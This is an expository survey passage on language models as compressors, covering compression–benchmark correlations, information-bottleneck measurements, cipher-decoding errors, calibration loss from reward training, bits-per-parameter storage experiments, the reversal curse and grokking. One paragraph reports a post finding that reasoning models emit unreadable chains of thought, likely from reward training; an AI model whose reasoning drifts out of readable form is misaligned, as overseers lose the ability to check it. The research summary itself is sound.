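A compression contest measures only how well a program predicts text. If good compressors are also intelligent, as Hutter believes, then models with a lower log-loss should also do better on tests that don't measure compression. Researchers have checked this on released models. They have also used the training objective to predict where models should make mistakes, and then tested those predictions.

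### Loss on new text and benchmark scores

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* found its correlation of about −0.95 on 31 base models from 2023 and early 2024. Nineteen were general models, nine were specialized for code and three for mathematics. They included Mixtral and Jamba, whose architectures differ from the usual transformer. The researchers collected about 100 million characters each of web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, all dated from June to October 2023 so that the models were unlikely to have trained on them.

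"Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly" (Huang et al., 2024) measures compression in bits per character, because tokenizers cut text differently, and gives every model 1,900 tokens of context, because a longer context lowers the loss. It compares models' compression of text about general knowledge, code and mathematics with their scores on tests of the same subject, such as programming problems for code. Over all three subjects together, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.93, and a straight line predicted a model's average score to within about 3 points. The correlation was much weaker when the text and test covered different subjects, such as code and general knowledge.

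Some models scored higher on benchmarks than expected from their loss. Alibaba's three Qwen models did so in mathematics, and they gave suspiciously high probabilities to the rarest words in two sets of test problems. They had probably seen the problems in training, so the researchers left these models out of the calculation. DeepSeek's coding models also scored higher than expected, perhaps because of private training data, but the researchers could not check this. Developers can evidently raise a model's benchmark score without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

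More parameters, more training text and better-filtered text all lower a model's loss and raise its scores. The correlation would therefore appear even if a low loss did nothing by itself. The mismatched pairs rule out the crudest version of this objection, since if size alone explained the correlation, loss on any kind of text would predict any score equally well. But good mathematical training data would still improve both the prediction of mathematics papers and the answers to mathematics questions. The study shows that loss on new text is a good indicator of capability in base models of that period, but it provides little evidence about why they are capable.

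### What a representation keeps

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) looked for compression inside the network in *Learning is Forgetting*. For each token in a text, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers called a representation. They asked how much a representation retains about the text so far, and how much of that helps to predict what follows.

Their framework comes from rate-distortion theory, Shannon's account of lossy compression. The rate is the number of bits a lossy code keeps, and the distortion is the error in what you get back. A smaller JPEG has a lower rate and a higher distortion. The information bottleneck, which Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek introduced in 2000, defines error by what you want the data for. Let $X$ be the input, $Z$ its representation and $Y$ the thing to predict. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits by which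 knowing $Z$ reduces your uncertainty about $X$. The best representation minimizes

$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z),$$

where a larger $\beta$ puts more weight on prediction.

Suppose the input is one of four equally likely words, two always followed by a noun and two always followed by a verb. A representation that distinguishes all four words holds 2 bits about the input, but only 1 bit about whether a noun or a verb comes next. A representation that merges the words followed by the same part of speech holds only 1 bit about the input, but keeps the 1 bit about what comes next.

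Conklin and colleagues call the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$ the optimality of a representation. It is 0.5 for the first representation and 1 for the second. It can't exceed 1, because a representation computed from the input can't contain more information about the output than about the input. Often it can't reach 1 either. If the noun or verb follows as expected only 90% of the time, the merged representation holds 0.53 bits about the next word and has a ratio of 0.53, even though it keeps only useful information.

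The true frontier of the information bottleneck accounts for this unpredictability. Conklin and colleagues couldn't calculate it for vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens, so they measured the distance to the simpler line where the ratio is 1, which they acknowledge is generally a looser bound. A ratio below 1 can therefore mean that a model keeps useless information, or only that the text is hard to predict.

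To estimate the mutual information, they scattered 100 random reference points on a sphere at each layer, assigned each representation mostly to the points nearest its direction, and measured how spread out the assignments were. They used 10,000 samples of web text and grouped the representations by the current token or by a run of up to four tokens.

They ran the estimate on checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, a forerunner of Olmo 3, saved throughout pretraining. In the first phase, the representations gained information about the text that followed. In the second, which started once the loss began to level off, they lost information about the current token but kept most of their information about the output, and so moved towards the line. The 32-billion-parameter version did the same, but the 1-billion version moved away from the line in the second phase. With longer runs of tokens, the representations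 lost information about both input and output in the second phase, perhaps because every output in running text soon becomes an input.

Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky had predicted these two phases in 2015, and Tishby and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv saw them in small networks that classify handwritten digits. Other researchers disputed how general the phases were. According to Conklin and colleagues, Andrew Saxe and others showed in 2019 that the second phase can result from the choice of non-linearity, the formula each unit applies to its input. The same year, Ziv Goldfeld and others showed that networks can generalize without compressing.

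Compression is also hard to measure. A network without randomness turns each input into one exact list of numbers, and different inputs almost never produce the same list. The network therefore discards almost no information, and how much it seems to discard depends on how coarsely the lists are sorted. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 reference points and with other texts. They say their entropy estimates apply only to a particular sample, which is enough to compare models but doesn't give the true entropy. With runs of four tokens, some models appeared to cross the line, which is impossible.

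They then compared 47 released models with their average scores on six benchmarks:

| Quantity in the representations | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the current token | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of output to input information | 0.52 |
| Information about people's preferences | 0.76 |

Conklin and colleagues got the last figure by taking pairs of answers and measuring how much information the representations contain about which one raters had preferred. This is the strongest result, but it has little to do with compression. Raters tend to prefer correct answers, as they point out, so a model whose representations separate good answers from bad ones can be expected to do well on tests. Preference information also predicted to some extent how well models follow precise instructions (0.39), but the ratio did not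 (0.07).

Conklin and colleagues also calculated correlations that adjust for the number of parameters. But the models differ in training data too, and better data could improve both the ratio and the scores. The study doesn't test the copy claim either, because it measures what a network drops from the text it is processing, which isn't a direct measure of how much of the corpus its parameters hold.

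Researchers can sometimes work out exactly what information a good predictor should keep. *What Should Embeddings Embed?* argues that the representations of next-token predictors correspond to predictive sufficient statistics, which are summaries of the past that lose nothing useful for predicting what comes next. For example, ten tosses of a coin with unknown bias have 1,024 possible sequences, but predicting the next toss requires only the number of heads, which has 11 possible values.

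### Likely and unlikely answers to the same cipher

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used the training objective to predict mistakes that would otherwise be surprising. They argued that a system trained for next-token prediction, also called autoregression, should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in a task where likelihood is irrelevant.

One such task is the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, like the shift of 13 that people on internet forums use to hide spoilers. Decoding is mechanical, so it shouldn't matter what the message says. McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They had another model make these sentences less likely by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length ("Are dogs yet climbing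 a jungle of their own?"). Then they shuffled the words of the altered sentences to make the least likely set. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones.

They derive the effect from Bayes' rule, by which the best answer is the one that maximizes

$$P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output}).$$

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text. For a cipher, the first factor should be zero for every answer except the correct one. But a network's estimates are never that exact, so the second factor can determine which answer it gives. When the correct answer was "their names were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted".

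Suppose the coded letters favour "chanted" over "changed" by 9 to 1, but "changed" is 50 times as likely in that sentence. Combined, the odds favour "changed" by 50 to 9, so a model that samples in proportion writes the wrong word about 85% of the time. In terms of code lengths, "changed" takes 5.6 fewer bits to write and 3.2 more bits to reconcile with the coded letters, so its total description is shorter. A good compressor of ordinary text has this bias towards likely words, and the bias causes errors when the model decodes a cipher.

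Task frequency should matter too, since a model learns less about rare tasks. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common on the web. GPT-4 got 82% right with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is no harder to carry out. It put words in alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time and in reverse alphabetical order 32% of the time. In a large collection of web pages, alphabetical order is mentioned about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%. General trouble with working backwards is therefore unlikely to explain the difference for words.

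In 2024, McCoy and colleagues published a version in PNAS that extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The probability of the answer had a significant effect in nearly every case. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, so its decoding method seems to have been more general, though it still did best with a shift of 13.

Unlike the coding theorem, these results could have come out otherwise, but they don't show that next-token prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues note that any system that models the distribution of text would probably favour likely answers, and that any statistical learner would probably do worse on rare tasks. They claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models can't do the harder ones. In most of the tests they asked for the answer directly, although they knew that letting a model work step by step can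 raise its accuracy a lot.

### The same test on a reasoning model

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained with rewards to work through problems at length before answering. The team from the cipher study soon tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024). Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

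The effect of a task's rarity on accuracy nearly disappeared with o1-preview. When asked to form a word from the second letters of a list of words, GPT-4 was right 3% of the time and o1-preview 99.9%. But on harder tasks, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter, o1-preview did better on the common version of the task than on the rare one.

Even when o1-preview was equally accurate on the common and rare versions of a task, it sometimes used more tokens on the rare one. OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. The model used far more tokens to take the second letters of words than the first letters, although it got almost every answer right in both cases. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct answer was an unlikely text. A model that makes no mistakes on these tasks could therefore still show the effect of its training in how many tokens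 it uses.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) repeats the GPT-4 figures as an illustration but doesn't test newer models, which have improved a great deal. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) mentions an OpenAI reasoning model that solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. Such a model would probably decode more than half of the unlikely sentences, so the 47% figure is best read as a 2024 result.

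### What post-training changes

Instruction tuning a base model still minimizes log-loss, but only on instructions paired with good answers. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* excludes instruction-tuned models because they are no longer general-purpose compressors. They can still compress ordinary text when used with a coder, but the files may be longer.

Training on rewards replaces log-loss as the objective. The model generates answers, and the algorithm makes the ones with high rewards more probable. Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 70% and answer B 30%, and on questions like this A is right 70% of the time and B the other 30%. These probabilities give the lowest possible average log-loss, 0.88 bits. If the model instead gets a reward of 1 for each right answer, sampling from these probabilities gets an average reward of 0.58, while always answering A gets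 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the model to give A a probability near 100%, even though A is right only 70% of the time.

Developers often limit this by penalizing the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. If $p(y)$ is the starting probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ its expected reward and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty, the best new probabilities are

$$q(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

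With $\lambda = 0.2$, the probability of A in the example rises from 70% to about 95%, and the log-loss rises from 0.88 to 1.31 bits. The model is now badly calibrated, meaning that its probabilities no longer match how often it is right. OpenAI similarly found, in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, that the base model's confidence on a multiple-choice exam closely matched its accuracy, and that post-training weakened the match. Rewards can also encourage calibration, if developers reward the model for stating accurate probabilities.

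Reward training can also move a model's writing away from anything in its corpus. *Reasoning models sometimes output illegible chains of thought*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, reports that two reasoning models from DeepSeek produce some unreadable text before their answers. The base model they were built from almost never does, and the post suggests reward training is the likely cause. Such text would take a very large number of bits to encode with the base model's probabilities.

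Post-training seems to change the information kept in a model's representations less than pretraining does. Conklin and colleagues found that post-trained Llama models held more information about people's preferences than the base versions, while information about the input hardly changed. Among Google's Gemma models, only the newest release showed a consistent increase in preference information. They suggest that pretraining does the broad compression and post-training edits the result.

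A reasoning model may even compress better in one respect. It could read the first half of a paper, reason about what comes next and write a forecast, which a second model would use to predict the rest. The receiver also has the first half and can reproduce the forecast, just as it could reproduce Haiku's questions, so any improvement in prediction shortens the file. This takes much more computation.

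Ranard (2026) built a benchmark that measures how much a model's forecast helps predict the rest of an equation. The model sees part of a technical paper and the beginning of an equation, then writes a forecast of what follows. A separate model assigns a probability to the real ending with and without the forecast. If the forecast raises the probability eightfold, it saves three bits in encoding the ending. As a control, the benchmark replaces the forecast with recent text from the paper, since extra text might help even if it forecasts nothing. The benchmark needs no human grading, and it can test a model trained on rewards even if that model has become worse at assigning probabilities to ordinary text.

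### Skill or the speed of learning it

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* equates intelligence with average test scores, much as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. François Chollet rejected this kind of definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a score measures skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how hard the new tasks are to generalize to. He designed the ARC puzzles to test this.

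If Chollet is right, neither set of correlations measures intelligence. Both studies would treat two models with the same loss and the same scores as equally intelligent, even if one had needed a hundred times as much text to reach them. GPT-4's results on the cipher would be strong evidence against its intelligence. A person who can undo a shift of 3 needs almost no practice to undo a shift of 2, but GPT-4 scored 76% on a shift of 3 and 2% on a shift of 2.

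Compression can capture part of this. With a prequential code, a model that learns a new task from ten examples produces a shorter file than one that needs a thousand, even if both end up with the same loss. File length is therefore closer to Chollet's idea than final loss is. But it still depends on what the model knew at the start, which Chollet's definition requires adjusting for. Nobody has a good way to measure the prior knowledge of a model trained on trillions of tokens, so the definition is hard to apply directly to language models.

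## Experiments that plant facts to measure storage and recall

Finding out what a language model has stored is hard because outsiders rarely have its training corpus, and a right answer proves little even when they do. A model that correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from the same question and answer on a quiz site. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing thousands of people, writing biographies for them, and training a model on the biographies. They then know which facts the training data contained, how often each appeared, and in what words.

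*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) gives two more reasons for using invented biographies. No fact in them follows from another, so a right answer has to come from memory, not reasoning. Earlier work also suggests that small models trained on such biographies store and use facts much as large models do. Invented facts also have a known size in bits. If a program picks each person's university at random from a list of 300, each one takes log₂ 300 ≈ 8.2 bits to store, and nothing else in the corpus can reduce that number.

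### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 20 million people for *Physics of Language Models*, a series of papers on models trained with artificial data. Each person has a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. A program writes each fact into one of about 50 sentence patterns. The facts and the choice of pronoun take 47.6 bits per person to specify, a third of them for the birth date.

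Wording adds to a biography's loss too, so Allen-Zhu and Li added up the loss on just the tokens that give a name or a fact. If a birth date takes 16 bits to guess and the model needs only 3 bits to encode it, the model has stored the other 13. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters,

$$\text{bits per parameter} = \frac{N\left[(\log_2 N_0 - \ell_{\text{name}}) + (47.6 - \ell_{\text{facts}})\right]}{P},$$

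where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and the two $\ell$'s are the average number of bits the model needs to encode a person's name and facts. Even a perfect model can't predict which person the next biography is about. With 10 million people, that choice takes 23.3 bits, while picking any of the possible names takes 27.3, so the model gets credit for 4 bits per name. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from small corrections, the weights must take up at least as many bits as this method counts. Weights that take up $B$ bits have only $2^B$ possible states, so they can't distinguish more sets of facts than that.

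They trained networks of 1 million to 500 million parameters, mostly in the style of GPT-2. When each fact came up 1,000 times during training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth and width made no difference. Networks in the style of Llama and Mistral also reached about 2 bits. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) has since used the same kind of biographies to measure storage in models that reuse their layers.

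The models stored less when they saw each fact fewer times, about 1 bit per parameter with 100 exposures per fact. Rounding the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 barely reduced the amount stored, but rounding them to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of facts per parameter.

When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. They compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page, which can help a model learn which sources are worth storing. Web corpora contain a lot of junk, so a model trained on one probably stores less than the 2 bits per parameter that is possible under ideal conditions.

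### Reciting a fact and answering a question about it

A model can store a fact and still be unable to answer a question about it. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained models on biographies of 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. With one biography per person, the models could recite the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, they answered 96.6% correctly.

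To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read a person's facts from the numbers inside the network as it processed a biography. In models that had seen only one biography per person, the classifiers could rarely read the employer until just before the text named it. These models seem to have learned that someone with this birthday, this university and this major works at Meta, rather than that Anya Forger works at Meta. If so, a question that gives only her name doesn't help them recall her employer. The exception was the birth date, which always came right after the name. The models correctly answered 33% of the questions about it. In models trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the classifiers could read all the facts almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them.

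The model got better at answering questions about people with a single biography when some other people had several, so not every biography needs rewriting. Mixing question-and-answer pairs about half the people into the pretraining data also worked. With only one biography per person, models trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half.

A model may have trouble using a fact even when it can state that fact on request. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) started with a model that could give people's birth dates almost perfectly and trained it to say whether someone was born in an even-numbered month. After 10,000 training examples, it was right 75.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month first, it was right 94.2% of the time.

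### Random text and a full model

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured capacity with sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities. Because the sequences contain no patterns, a model that hasn't memorized any of a sequence needs 11 bits per token, or 704 bits in total, to encode it, whatever else it has learned. If a trained model can encode a sequence in 200 bits, it must have stored the other 504. They trained each model on sets of different sizes, added up the stored bits for each set, and took the largest total as the model's capacity.

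When a set was small enough, a model memorized all of it. Beyond a certain size, adding more sequences did not increase the total amount memorized. Capacity averaged 3.5 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.8 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the model file added little storage. Morris and colleagues summarize the result as about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters held about 25 million bits, enough for 36,000 of the sequences.

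With real text, a model can also lower its loss by learning patterns that many passages share. To separate this from memorization, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a larger reference model trained on much more text. If the reference model needs 180 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 150, they count the 30-bit difference as memorization. If the smaller model needs more bits than the reference model, they count none. A weaker reference model would make more of the smaller model's knowledge look like memorization.

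Memorization of web text rose with the size of the dataset until the model was full, and then fell. Loss on unseen text got worse as the dataset approached the model's capacity and improved quickly once the dataset exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with no room to store passages separately has to store what they have in common. The timing fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that running out of room makes a model generalize. Apertus 8B trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, so it must have run out of room very early in training.

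A model that has reached its capacity memorizes some passages better than others. One model with 20 million parameters, trained well past that point on mostly English text, could recite an entire Japanese passage from a single token. Seventeen of the twenty passages it had memorized best contained text in languages other than English.

### What the figures mean for an 8-billion-parameter model

The different figures come partly from different ways of counting. Allen-Zhu and Li give no credit for storing sentence patterns or the names of the 300 universities, although these take up room too. With random sequences, everything the model stores counts. Morris and colleagues also trained for much longer. They showed each model about 2 billion sequences, so one from a set of 100,000 came up about 20,000 times. Their task may be easier as well, since the model only has to continue a fixed string,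 while a biography model has to recall facts in many different wordings. (Morris and colleagues say that the 2-bit estimate came from rounding weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li measured it in models with 16-bit weights and rounded them afterwards.)

Estimates from random data also vary. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues, using random labels and its own small transformers, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter, or 0.83 with a slightly different line fit. All of these figures are lower limits on what the networks could hold, because training may not find the best way to use the weights.

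| What the model had to store | Bits per parameter | Room in an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 2 GB |
| The same, with weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 1 GB |
| Random labels | 0.8 | 0.8 GB |
| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Upper limit set by 16-bit weights | 16 | 16 GB |

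The last column assumes that storage keeps growing in proportion to the number of parameters. This is a long extrapolation, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity in models of up to 20 million parameters, and Allen-Zhu and Li in models of up to 500 million. If it holds, Apertus 8B can store between 1 and 4 gigabytes, which is less than its file size of 16 gigabytes. A lossless file of its corpus would be at least 1,400 times as large as that capacity. Even at 4 gigabytes, the Gutenberg books in Dolma would take up more than half of the capacity, compared with an eighth of the model's file size.

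Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, so a 7-billion-parameter model could hold all of it if it saw every fact about 1,000 times. They didn't measure this.

### Facts that a model can recall in only one direction

The capacity experiments test recall of each fact with its parts in the same order as in training. Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested the opposite order in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They had GPT-4 make up names and descriptions, then paired them at random, for example "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that this keeps the facts from conflicting with anything in the pretraining corpus.

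The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 facts that always gave the name first and 30 that always gave the description first. The model saw each fact in 30 different wordings. It also saw 30 other facts in both orders, in case this helped it learn that such statements can be turned around. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, answered new questions about the one-way facts as follows:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
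|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Strict marking partly explains the 50%, because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. It doesn't explain the zeros, because for facts learned with the name first, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the same set. Changing the model size or training settings, or using a larger dataset, made no difference. Llama 1 also failed. So did models trained on instructions such as "Answer with X when you see question Y" when they were then asked question Y.

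The model can apply the rule that "A is B" implies "B is A" to text in its prompt, but not to a fact it learned in training. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 "A is B" as part of the question, along with three worked examples, and asked for A from B. The largest three versions were right every time, and the smallest, with 350 million parameters, scored at least 96.67% in each direction.

They also tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. This gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent's name and asked for a child, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even with ten tries at each. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 33% covers only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the other direction. Outsiders also don't know how often GPT-4's training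 data mentions each pair in each order. Post-training might have made GPT-4 reluctant to discuss private people, but Llama 1 base models also did much better at naming parents than children.

Allen-Zhu and Li found the reversal curse in models they trained from scratch, so fine-tuning isn't its cause. Their training biographies began with the person's name. Training on five different wordings of each biography had made ordinary questions easy for the models, but when given all of a person's other details, they almost never produced even the first name. The models could do this only if the training biographies gave some of the details before the name. Allen-Zhu and Li concluded that language models "cannot be used as databases". They also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, and it gave the next sentence 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time.

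### Why the reverse direction is missing

Suppose that the training text is "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", with $A$ for the composer and $B$ for the piece. Leaving out the word "composed", the number of bits a model needs for the sentence is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(A)} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(B \mid A)}.$$

Training on this sentence makes the piece more probable after the composer. It doesn't directly improve $P(A \mid B)$, which is needed to answer "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?", because that term isn't in the formula. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives the same explanation. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update may change the network's representation of Hawthorne to include the piece. It would make sense to change the representation of the piece too, since a later question might need it, but the update only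 improves the prediction of the next tokens.

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified model. You can picture the model's weights as a table, with one block of entries that maps composers to pieces and another that maps pieces to composers. If the model trains only on sentences that name the composer first, the second block stays at zero.

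Another explanation concerns binding, or how a network connects pieces of information about the same thing. Boshi Wang and Huan Sun have conjectured that a transformer represents a person differently when it reads the name than when it has to predict it, so a fact attached to one representation is not attached to the other. The two explanations are compatible, since a loss that never rewards the reverse direction does little to bring the two representations together.

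### Remedies and newer models

The simplest remedy for the reversal curse is to change the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse order, but kept names and other chosen phrases intact. These models did better than ordinary ones on standard tests when both had the same original text, and far better on reversal tasks when both used the same amount of computation. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest rewriting documents so that important facts also appear in the other order. They noticed that GPT-4 could find the Bible verse before a given one by stating the verse's number, subtracting one, and recalling the text with that number. This works because Bible text on the web often has numbers both before and after the verses.

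Changing the training objective can also reduce the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling in blanks, got about 80% on a reversal task where Llama got 0%. Fine-tuning Llama with a method called BICO raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Masked diffusion models, which learn to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, also suffer less from the curse.

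But training a model to fill in blanks using the text on both sides doesn't ensure that it can recall a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models trained this way, like BERT, struggle even with questions in the original order unless the answer is a single word or several independent words. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared two fill-in-the-blank training objectives on four reversal benchmarks. The models could recall a fact in reverse only if training had made them predict the entity that the reverse question asks for. Even then, they seemed to store the two directions separately, rather than as one fact they could recall either way.

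Papers from 2026 still treat the curse as a problem for ordinary left-to-right training, but it is less clear how much it affects the released models of 2025 and 2026. Berglund and colleagues tested models from 2023, and Allen-Zhu and Li checked GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024, so GPT-4's 33% doesn't show how a current flagship would score. A model that reasons before answering could also get around the problem by listing famous actors and recalling the mother of each. That would help with Tom Cruise, but not with someone the model wouldn't list.

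### A store of facts or a store of text

A database needs to record only once that Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* for users to find it by composer or by title. If a model's parameters were a compressed description of the world, you would expect the model to answer questions in both directions too, because the fact is the same either way. A compressor of token sequences only has to predict text in the order in which it appears. The reversal curse is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that models compress the world than against the claim that they compress their training data.

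The world claim could still hold for regularities such as grammar or arithmetic. The copy claim doesn't fit the results perfectly either. A model trained on five versions of Anya Forger's biography can answer questions about her employer that weren't in its training data, so it has stored more than a string of words. It has learned to get from her name to her employer, but not from her employer to her name.

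The reversal curse also shows that a real model falls short of an ideal compressor of text. Many corpora state facts in both orders, sometimes in the same document, and a compressor that can infer one order from the other needs fewer bits the second time. Suppose a model is trained on biographies of 100,000 people and then has to encode a text that gives all of one person's details before the name. The name takes 16.6 bits if the model can't use the details to identify the person, and almost none if it can. Berglund and colleagues similarly call the curse a failure of meta-learning, since the corpus shows that facts often appear in both orders.

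The reversal curse probably matters little for well-known facts, because training corpora state them in both orders. A model that has read many accounts of Valentina Tereshkova will have seen both that she was the first woman in space and that the first woman in space was Tereshkova, so it can answer questions in either direction without reversing anything. But Berglund and colleagues expect that many rarer facts appear in only one order, and Golovneva and colleagues argue that this is why the curse persists even with trillions of training tokens. For example, many pages about Tom Cruise mention his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but few pages are about her.

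## Experiments on whether compression yields rules and models of the world

Nothing about Anya Forger's birthday determines where she works, so a network can learn her biography only by memorizing it. But much of what people write about follows rules, and a rule usually takes up less room than a list of the cases it covers. A network without room for all the cases should therefore have to find the rules that generate them. If that's right, a network that compresses the corpus enough has to model the world. Researchers can test this by training small networks on data whose rules they chose.

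### Chain reactions and detective novels

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued in a June 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post that large models have to see analogies between different things to fit in everything they know. He said a large model has about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the model knows thousands of times more than any one person. He once asked GPT-4, which couldn't search the web at the time, why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. It answered that both are chain reactions, on very different scales of time and energy. A compost heap generates heat faster as it gets hotter, just as a bomb produces neutrons faster when it has more of them. Hinton believes that GPT-4 had stored the idea of a chain reaction once during training, plus the ways in which each example differs.

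Suppose each of 100 chain reactions takes 1,000 bits to describe, and 600 of those bits are the same for all of them. Storing the descriptions separately takes 100,000 bits, while storing the common part only once reduces the total to 40,600. But GPT-4's answer doesn't show that it stores the facts this way. It could have known about compost and bombs separately and worked out the comparison when Hinton asked.

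In Sana's podcast interview *Geoffrey Hinton*, Hinton describes an older experiment that is easier to interpret. He trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with half of the training labels wrong, and its error still fell to 5% or less. A network that had only memorized its labels would have done much worse. If the wrong labels are random, they follow no pattern, so the simple rule that fits the most labels is the correct one.

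In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Ilya Sutskever called text "a projection of the world" and said that better prediction gives the network a sharper picture of the world behind the text. His example was a detective novel that ends with the detective about to name the criminal, where predicting the name requires having followed the plot. He also recalled an early result at OpenAI, in which a small network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews turned out to contain a single unit that tracked whether the review was positive or negative.

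But with eight suspects, solving the mystery saves at most 3 bits, while encoding a 100,000-token novel takes about 270,000 bits. A network with limited capacity would not store anything that helps with only one novel. It might store a general way to recognize who has a motive, since that would save a few bits in each of thousands of stories.

### Memorizing first and finding the rule later

The standard test case for rule-finding is modular addition, which is how you add hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the rule is a shorter description than a full table of answers, because a clock with $p$ hours needs $p^2$ table entries but only one rule. For a clock with 97 hours, the table has 9,409 entries of 6.6 bits each, or about 62,000 bits. A program that adds two numbers and subtracts 97 when the sum is 97 or more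 is far shorter.

Researchers train a network on part of the table and test it on the rest. In 2022, Alethea Power and others at OpenAI found that small networks can get every training example right while still failing the test, then start to pass it much later. They called this grokking. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports the same delay. Neel Nanda and others worked out how one small transformer eventually did the sums. It placed the numbers around circles and added their angles, as you would on a clock.

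Once a network has memorized its examples, learning the rule can reduce the training loss only slightly. The compression account says training still favours the rule because it has a shorter description. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) measured description length during training by removing as much detail from the weights as a set tolerance allowed, then compressing the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. The compressed size peaked while the network was memorizing and fell as it began to generalize. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) found a similar drop with other measures of complexity, though it presents its explanation of training in transformers as a hypothesis, not a proof.

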